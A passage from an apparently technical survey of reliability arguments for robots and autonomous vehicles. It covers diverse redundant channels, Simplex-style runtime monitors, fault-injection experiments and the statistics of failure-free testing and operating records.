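Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that use different methods, and shows that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. A covariance replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the channels fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts. The robot's camera has trouble distinguishing grey overalls from grey racking, but the laser scanner measures distance and does not need colour contrast. The scanner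 can miss somebody lying below its beam, but the camera can detect them. However, thick dust could cause both sensors to fail.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Researchers can test whether programs fail independently by having many people write the same program. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted program that had already been through several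 million.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. The least reliable program, also from California, failed on 9,656 tests but shared only 15 of those failures with another Virginia program, close to the 11 expected under independence. The average for all 27 programs would therefore be a poor guide to any particular pair.

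About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Some students also forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical methods and geometry, not to the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

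The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other problems. They conclude that the combined reliability of multiple versions may be lower than if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

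Cost used to limit the use of multiple versions of a program, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment again with many implementations of the same specification. If one language model writes all the versions, they may not be diverse, because it could put the same misunderstanding into each.

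### Shared errors in perception

Perception networks have the same problem, because some scenes are hard for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of diverse perception systems are generally more reliable than their individual members, but the benefit for a particular machine is hard to estimate. They call it simplistic to take two systems that each fail on 10⁻⁴ of demands and claim 10⁻⁸ for the pair. They add that the hard cases do not seem to run out as developers collect more of them. One example is the pedestrian who was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, a case they doubt any test set would have included.

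Testing can reveal that two channels are dependent, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it can support modest confidence that they are independent, but it cannot support a combined failure rate like 10⁻⁸. Checking that rate would take several hundred million demands, and by then the team would have tested the complete system directly and would not need to multiply the channels' failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about separately written programs. They also find the theoretical arguments too weak to justify assuming independence.

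Another option is to compare a network's output with a source that is not a network. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén design a landing aid that uses neural networks to find runway lights and markings in bad weather. The system compares the networks' detections with a database of each runway, so the pilot sees a wrong result only if the networks and the database are both wrong. They also consider using two diverse networks that would each detect everything, but note that the benefit would be hard to measure except through validation tests.

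The database works because runways do not move. A stored map of the warehouse would not have helped the technician, because it would have shown a clear aisle with an end wall 12 metres away, which matched the perception network's mistaken output.

### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities across layers is legitimate in some cases. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might be able to claim that it has no design faults.

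Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different kind of probability for each channel:

- p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the first channel fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the second channel is imperfect, meaning that its design would make it fail on at least one possible demand.

The probability that both channels fail on a demand is then at most

p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

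Hard demands do not invalidate this calculation. A hard demand makes the first channel more likely to fail, but it does not affect whether the second channel contains a fault. The bound also assumes that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does, which is the worst case.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two channels may be linked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, address this problem. Suppose an assessor's usual figures are 10⁻³ for p<sub>A</sub> and 10⁻² for p<sub>B</sub>, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the designers misunderstood the plant, which would make both figures ten times worse. The average values are 1.9 × 10⁻³ and 1.9 × 10⁻², and their product is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The correct average of the product is

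0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

which is three times as high. The mathematics is the same as for hard inputs, except that the variation is now in the assessor's beliefs.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for anything that could defeat both channels:

probability of failure per demand ≤ C + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p<sub>A</sub> and 10⁻² for p<sub>B</sub>, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. They think C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but chose the higher figure partly because UK assessors commonly reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system. The recommended UK limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵.

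They also describe a way to avoid a separate figure for C. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p<sub>A</sub> is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p<sub>B</sub> is too, then the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 10⁻⁸ of demands. The assessor multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, 5 and 10 per cent. This works even if the doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15 per cent doubt, and if the claim is wrong, the system might fail on far more than 10⁻⁸ of demands.

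Layers can fail together from a common cause hidden in their requirements, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. The chosen computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a flawed idea of what made a computer healthy. They want monitors to check properties close to the safety of the whole system, because software often still meets its own detailed requirements when the system is in danger.

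### Could a verified network be the second channel?

In this argument, a perfect channel never allows the critical failure, which for the warehouse robot is hitting somebody. The robot's control network cannot be perfect, because in the technician's case it fails on the same demand as the camera and the perception network. p<sub>B</sub> is therefore 1, and the bound is p<sub>A</sub> × 1, so the network does not lower it. Littlewood and Rushby warn against treating a valid proof as perfection, because the specification may be wrong. A proof is evidence that p<sub>B</sub> is small only if the proved property is close to the safety property that matters.

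The argument also excludes some very good perception networks. A network that missed one person in a million would be far better than the sensors in the robot example, but a single known miss shows that it is imperfect. An assessor could still count it as an ordinary channel, but would then have to estimate how often it failed together with the other channels.

A different verified network might qualify, such as a small one that reads the laser scanner's distance and the wheel speed and decides when to brake. The developers could prove a property for every reading the sensors can produce, repeat the checks on the robot's own computer, and use a model of the brakes to prove that the robot stops in time. The specification, the brake model or the verifier could still be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p<sub>B</sub> between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed conventional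 software. To claim similar values, the network's developers would have to argue that their evidence was as strong.

The designers would also have to explain why they used a network. An ordinary program could compare the distance with the braking distance in one line, and an assessor could check that line by reading it. A network is more useful where no short rule exists, as with ACAS Xu's huge table of advisories. But Bak and Tran found collisions with the early ACAS Xu prototype, so it was not perfect. Their collision-free result for a narrower range of speeds would be a better starting point for a claim of perfection, despite its generous assumptions.

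The network could instead be the first channel, with a simple monitor as the possibly perfect second one. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to systems in which a complex system performs the task and a simple monitor raises an alarm. As in a Simplex system, a proof about the network would then only make dangerous commands rarer, and the monitor would still need information about where people are.

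### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) comes close to calculating whether imperfect perception channels can be good enough in combination for driverless freight trains. It sets a target of less than 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, the limit for SIL 3. A dangerous miss is a report of a clear track when there is an obstacle on it.

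The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or if there is a fault in the parts that combine their results.

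The calculation is short:

1. Each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues say that, on published results, neither kind of channel can currently get below 2 per cent.
2. If its two channels are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles.
3. If the modules are also independent, all three miss 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ of obstacles.
4. The train meets an obstacle or bad camera conditions twice every 24 hours, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour.

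This is almost 300 times better than the target. (The paper puts the rate for a single module at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake does not affect the final figure.)

The result depends almost entirely on independence. At two demands a day, the target allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about 1.2 times in a million. If just two obstacles in a million were of a kind that no channel recognised, the system would miss the target, however well it did on the rest. Or suppose that the channels miss 40 per cent of the obstacles in a hard tenth of cases and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4 per cent overall, but all six now miss the same obstacle with a probability of

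0.1 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The dangerous misses rise to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100,000 times the calculated rate and 340 times the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for whether the two channels are independent. For each test image, software identifies the pixels that determined each channel's answer. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two channels' choices of pixels are related, and if they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. This should catch channels that process images in similar ways. But two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object in a dark tunnel. To support the calculated rate, the developers would need to rule out shared misses at a level of about one in a million, which is much harder than finding no relation in a test.

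Fog, snow and sandstorms could affect every camera, so the design relies on at least one channel in a module to detect the poor conditions and trigger an emergency stop. The calculation does not cover how often the train would stop unnecessarily, although a false alarm from any one of the six channels would make it brake.

The existing railway standard, EN 50129, also accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore base their case for the networks on ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products. They limit the claim to train speeds of up to 120 kilometres per hour, because they found no published failure probabilities for camera systems at higher speeds. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) judge in a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*,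 that a trustworthy safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains is infeasible today.

### Limits on credit

Chemical plants use a cruder rule for layers whose reliability is hard to establish. Under the process-industry standard IEC 61511, an analyst may assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of 10, unless the owner builds and maintains it as a safety system. The analyst also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years.

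The floor would make little difference to the robot's total rate of dangerous commands. Before the proof, the control network's errors caused 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous commands per hour. With the floor, the developers could claim that the proof cut this to 10⁻⁵ instead of zero, so the total would drop by 39 per cent instead of 40. Perception errors would still cause almost all of the remaining dangerous commands.

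The factor of 10 applies to protective layers, and the robot's control network would not count as one. Under the AIChE's definition, an independent protection layer must work regardless of what started the scenario. The control network may have started the scenario, or may be acting on the wrong estimate that started it.

A separate verified network with its own sensor could count as a layer. If an assessor treated it like an ordinary control system, the process-industry rule would credit it with reducing the failure probability by a factor of 10 at most. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a second channel reduces the probability by a factor of 50, from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. To claim a factor of 50, the developers would have to convince an assessor that the second channel is 99 per cent likely to have no faults and that common causes defeat both channels on no more than 1 demand in 100,000.

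The robot's shared brakes would make the second condition impossible to meet. If 5 per cent of the scanner stop's failures also disabled the new channel, C would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the total 6 × 10⁻⁵. The developers could then claim a factor of about 17. A better proof could raise this to at most 20 unless they also gave the new channel its own brakes.

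## Experiments on systems with several layers

Calculated failure rates depend on assumptions about how layers behave together, some of which an experiment can check by making one layer fail on purpose. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that such tests report reaction times, false alarms, safety margins, and how often the machine completes its task and recovers from danger. Most experiments below report only some of these figures.

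### A safety layer that uses the network's output

Perception Simplex adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector to a self-driving car. The detector groups laser-scanner readings by their geometry and uses no machine learning. It is certain to find a stationary obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it would be certain to find a half-metre-high box only within 20 metres. If the scanner took a reading every half-second and the brakes took 6 metres per second off the speed every second, the car could not safely exceed about 46 kilometres per hour.

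When the networks miss an obstacle that the detector finds, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But the detector does not locate lanes, so the safety layer can also stop the car for something parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two links to reduce these stops. One gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that a network detects. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. The other link sends the obstacle's position to the route planner, which can propose a new path before the safety layer brakes.

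The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had detected nothing. They ran each arrangement 10 times with the obstacle in the car's lane and 10 times with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Collisions, obstacle in the next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
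|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Network and safety layer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Network and safety layer with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but without lane information it also stopped nine of the ten cars that could have driven past. With lane information, it stopped three. If lane information made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about 2 per cent of such experiments. Even the cars that finished took over 40 per cent longer than the unprotected car, which drove too fast for the safety layer to guarantee a stop.

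The driving network in that simulator could not accept instructions about obstacles, so the researchers tested the planner link in a different simulator with a different planner. They never ran the two links together. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with the planner link. The paper gives no result for the same planner without the link, so the link's contribution is unknown.

With the lane link, the safety guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary or moving away, the sensors work, and the lane detector and the network's obstacle detector are independent. The paper defines independence as neither detector feeding information to the other. The safety layer must not use the output of an earlier step in the network's obstacle detection, because one fault there could then cause errors in both detectors.

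The guarantee covers missed obstacles, but not wrong lane boundaries. The paper argues that a car with wrong lane boundaries is dangerous anyway, much as a car with failed brakes is. But the link makes things worse if both detectors fail. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 20 per cent of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time when nothing intervenes, and that a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 92 per cent with the network alone and 20 per cent with the original safety layer. With the lane link it is

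0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56,

or 56 per cent. The experiment assumed correct lane detection throughout, so it measured the benefit of the link but not this cost.

The definition of independence is also weak. Two detectors that use the same camera image count as independent, even though glare could cause both to fail. In the experiment, both outputs came from a single driving network.

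### Two virtual machines on one computer

A monitor can also fail because the network's software crashes, runs late or comes under attack. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues ran a network and its safety functions on one computer under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. The network ran in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback controller ran in the other, which was the only one that could command the motors.

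The first experiment used the arrangement to balance a pole on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index, which was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. In the example shown, a push disturbed the pole, the network destabilized it further, and the fallback restored its balance.

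The monitor checked only the pole's current state, whereas the Simplex proof requires checking the state that the next command could produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this prediction to save computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. The omission never caused a problem in their experiments, but the pendulum's safety rested partly on those experiments instead of on a proof. The timing was also tight, since the control loop had to finish every 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds.

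The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre laboratory course with two bends. Its monitor used distances measured by a laser scanner in three directions. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. The team chose these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

| Test | What happened |
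|---|---|
| The controller commands nearly full speed, about 3 metres per second, towards a wall | The monitor slowed and stopped the rover before the wall |
| Someone throws a cardboard box in front of the rover | The monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| A simulated attacker doubles the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second | The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course |

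The team recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles, but the paper does not give the number of runs. It also has no matching runs with the monitor switched off, so it cannot show how many collisions the monitor prevented.

The rover made no false stops partly because the team made the side zones smaller. The corridor was about 2 metres wide, so cautious side limits would have caused many false stops. The team justified the smaller zones on the grounds that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. But a Simplex argument is not supposed to rely on the network's behaviour, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover still finished, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones were large enough.

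The attack did not test the hypervisor's isolation very hard either, because it used an input the researchers had built for the purpose. The paper discloses that three of its seven authors have ties to the company behind the hypervisor. The isolation covers only software, since the network and the monitor still shared one laser scanner.

### A verified stop on an inspection robot

Benjumea and colleagues used the same model of rover for Safe-ROS. Their main controller was a conventional route planner. They also intend the design for learned controllers, but their experiment did not include one. Three kinds of evidence support the stop function.

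| Part | Evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to stop | An exhaustive check of the decision program's possible behaviours | How soon the robot stops |
| The program that overrides the planner | A proof about a simplified model of the program | The Python program that ran on the robot |
| The whole robot | Tests in simulation and in a laboratory | Failure rates, since the paper gives no run counts |

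The property of the decision program guarantees only that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The property sets no deadline, because the checking tool could not express one. The program also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it issues the stop command, so the property would hold even if the motor cable had come loose and the robot kept moving.

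The proof about the override program shows that the robot receives a speed of zero whenever a stop request is in force, and the planner's command otherwise. In the model, a request stays in force until another message cancels it. But the paper says the program on the robot returns control to the planner once no new stop requests arrive. If that description is accurate, a lost message could restart the robot in a way that the proof does not cover. The description may just be loosely worded, but a proof about the model cannot show whether the program on the robot differs from it.

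In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points in a nuclear store. The stop function triggered so often that the team changed the planner's settings to keep its routes further from obstacles, but the function still triggered several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. These tests show that the parts work together, but they don't show how reliably, because there are no run counts or records of unnecessary stops.

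The planner and the stop function shared the laser scans, the computer and some software packages. The team wrote them in different programming languages, which gave them some diversity, but a power failure could still affect both. Benjumea and colleagues call the prototype a proof of concept and want a final version to have separate processors and redundant sensors. They also point out that stopping does not guarantee safety if the robot stops somewhere hazardous.

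### Taxiing with several monitors

An earlier demonstration had more varied sensing. Under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, Collins Aerospace and its partners added monitors to Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for aircraft that steer themselves on the ground. A network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline. In his slides, Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

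- One calculated the aircraft's position from its GPS velocity.
- One found the centreline with conventional image processing.
- One calculated the position from measured accelerations, for use when the first two were unavailable.
- One checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data.

A selector chose the position estimate with the smallest likely error, and a second program ordered the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The project generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

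To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They then repeated the test with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon. With the monitors on, the system slowed or halted the aircraft when it was about to stray too far. The slides do not include run counts, collision rates or false-stop rates. The team also switched on all the monitors together for the before-and-after comparison, so it does not show what each one added.

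The position monitors partly depended on one another. The image-processing monitor corrected the GPS monitor's position, and one of those two supplied the starting point for the acceleration monitor. An error in the image-processing monitor's estimate could therefore have spread to the other two. GPS and acceleration sensors do not depend on light, however, so they could still catch camera network failures caused by the time of day.

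Collins next worked on collision avoidance in flight, with landing and take-off decisions as further problems. In 2022, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu at NASA and Boeing, returned to taxiing in a flight simulator. They started the aircraft from many positions and headings and measured how far it strayed from the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. A monitor that intervened at 30 feet would interrupt nearly every run, but a much looser limit might let the aircraft leave the runway.

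The same simulations exposed a weakness in the system itself, which succeeded much more often from starting positions to the left of the centreline than from those to the right. He and colleagues suggest that this difference could guide a closer look at the training images, the camera's position or the steering controller. They also studied a camera partly covered by dirt or an insect. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* continued this work.

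### Switching before a recovery deadline

Unnecessary interventions are common in these experiments, and some newer designs try to avoid them by delaying the switch to a recovery mode while recovery is still certain. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a monitor calculates the latest time the recovery mode could still take over safely, and switches before then. The main controller's commands go through unchanged until the switch. The designers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode. They prove that this mode returns the machine to a reference path at a known rate despite limited disturbances and model errors.

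For the warehouse robot, the calculation is simple. At 2 metres per second and 4 metres from the technician, it needs 1.4 metres to stop, so the deadline is

(4 − 1.4) / 2 = 1.3 seconds away.

If the monitor used the perception network's estimate of 12 metres, it would calculate a deadline 5.3 seconds away, but the robot would reach the technician in 2 seconds. Switching later also leaves less margin for error in the estimate, so the method makes accurate sensing more important.

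Some related designs have run on physical machines, including two described in *Towards Safe World Models*. SafeDPA, which places a command-correcting filter over learned components, was tested on a radio-controlled car under disturbances that had not occurred in training. Recovery RL, which trains one controller for the task and another for recovery, was tested on physical obstacle avoidance. Its fallback is itself learned, so good test results are evidence of performance but not the proof that a Simplex fallback needs. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Hobbs, 2024) describes drone tests of learned controllers with run-time assurance for inspecting spacecraft.

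### Removing one layer at a time

To measure what a layer adds, researchers have to run the complete system with and without it. *Synergistic Simplex* comes closest to this comparison, because it counts outcomes for the network alone, for the network with the safety layer, and for the two combined with lane information.

A hypothetical experiment shows why testing each layer separately is not enough. Researchers stage 1,000 encounters between the warehouse robot and a dummy in which the robot's networks fail to stop it. The radar stop fails in 100 of these encounters, and the scanner stop fails in 50.

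| Stops switched on | Collisions if the two stops fail independently | Collisions if the radar stop fails whenever the scanner stop does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Radar stop only | 100 | 100 |
| Scanner stop only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 5 | 50 |

The separate tests give the same results in both columns, so only the run with both stops shows whether the radar prevents collisions that the scanner misses. In the first column, switching off the radar raises the number of collisions from 5 to 50. In the second, it makes no difference, so a safety case should give the radar no credit beyond the scanner's.

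Removing only one layer at a time can also give misleading results. If two layers detect exactly the same people, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both could be disastrous. A thorough experiment would therefore test combinations of layers. Five layers that can each be on or off have 32 combinations.

None of these experiments combines a verified network with a monitor, physical guards and redundant sensors. The taxiing demonstration used varied sensors without any proof about its network. Safe-ROS had proofs but no learned controller, and neither rover worked behind an interlocked fence. Still, a combined test looks feasible. Nesti and colleagues treated their rover's network as untrustworthy and did not try to verify it. Current tools could probably verify useful properties of it, because it has three inputs and 200 ReLUs, fewer than an ACAS Xu network.

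### What short experiments cannot measure

A system can complete ten runs without a collision and still have a high collision rate. If the true rate were 26 per cent, the chance of no collisions in ten independent runs would be about 5 per cent. Replays of the same recorded commands in the same clear weather are even weaker evidence, because they are close to repeating one test ten times.

After a long series of n independent runs without a failure, an engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To support the warehouse scanner stop's assumed rate of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. At one test every five minutes, this would take about ten days of continuous work. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests and nearly three years.

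*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that developers use Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound, to calculate in advance how many tests they need. In its example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, the inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests even if every test passed. An exact calculation for a series without failures gives 4.6 billion tests, which is still impossible with a physical robot.

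Researchers need fewer runs if they introduce faults deliberately, because they do not have to wait for the network to make a mistake. But they are then measuring how well the other layers handle the chosen faults, which may be easier to handle than real ones. In the driving experiment, the network missed an obstacle in daylight while the laser scanner was working. Real failures might happen in heavy rain that also affects the scanner, and researchers would need a separate estimate of how often this happens.

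Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. *Bounding the Black Box* suggests that a monitor could trigger a fallback when conditions move outside the tested range, as in extreme weather. Like a range check on a network's inputs, such a monitor works only for changes it can detect.

Experiments on new machines do not show how old ones will behave. The warehouse robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, which is within the scanner's 1.8-metre field. If wear reduced its braking by just under 30 per cent, it would need the full 1.8 metres, and any further wear would let it reach a kneeling technician. The robot could still pass every test in a two-week trial with new brake linings. The trial would also end before technicians grew tired of the gate interlock and bypassed it by taping a spare magnet to its switch.

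## Operating records and accident investigations

Operating records can document worn brakes and bypassed interlocks that a short trial misses. But few cover enough operating time to confirm a very low failure rate, and many omit how many hours the machines ran.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e<sup>−λn</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, an engineer sets this chance to 5 per cent:

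e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 95 per cent bound used for test runs also applies to operating hours. A claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour therefore requires 30 million failure-free hours. Running day and night, one robot would take about 3,400 years to collect them, and 1,000 robots would take 3.4 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Conditions also have to stay the same for an operating record to predict future performance. Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates, changes in the environment and new security threats among the reasons why past performance may not continue. If the warehouse robot's developers retrained the perception network every month, they would need about 41,000 robots running continuously to collect 30 million hours on one version.

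Other evidence can reduce the number of failure-free test hours needed. Without it, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure justify only even odds of another n hours without one. If assessors are already 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference allows them to expect about another 10n hours. A company could then start with a small fleet. Ten warehouse robots running around the clock log about 88,000 hours a year, so the company would need about 8,800 failure-free hours of testing, or about five weeks with all ten robots. A failure-free first year would then support a larger fleet in the second.

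Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, criticises this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start. For the warehouse robot, there might be good reason for such confidence in the scanner stop, but not in the perception network, which is known to miss people.

### Eleven aircraft and 57 million miles

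Auto GCAS automatically pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to crash into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map, so it does not need a neural network.

The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The 11 rescues are too few to confirm this figure. Even if the system had worked every time it was needed, 11 successes in a row would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than 24 per cent of the time. Showing a failure rate below 2 per cent with the same confidence would take about 150. The laboratory does not report flight hours, unnecessary activations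 or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The record is strong evidence that the system is worth having, but it does not show how much risk the system removes.

Accident rates are easier to calculate for driverless cars, because their operators record the miles driven. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes with a human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The study covers the miles Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark.

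That is good evidence about injuries, but the cars had driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95 per cent confident that its cars have fewer than 10 per billion miles. They also think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, which would take about 30 billion miles to confirm.

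Waymo's cars use neural networks to interpret their surroundings, but the comparison does not rely on any proof about those networks. It measures the whole service, including the sensors, monitors, choice of roads and remote staff, so it cannot isolate the laser sensors' contribution.

A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled its software that December. A car can pass many school buses illegally without hitting a child, so the fault might not have appeared in the crash statistics for years.

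### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Official data on industrial robots cover longer periods but rarely include operating hours. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched a national census of work deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe-injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used claims from an insurer that covers about two-thirds of the state's workers.

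| Source | What it counted | Cases | Cases with mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 7 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | Severe US accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio injury claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 64 |

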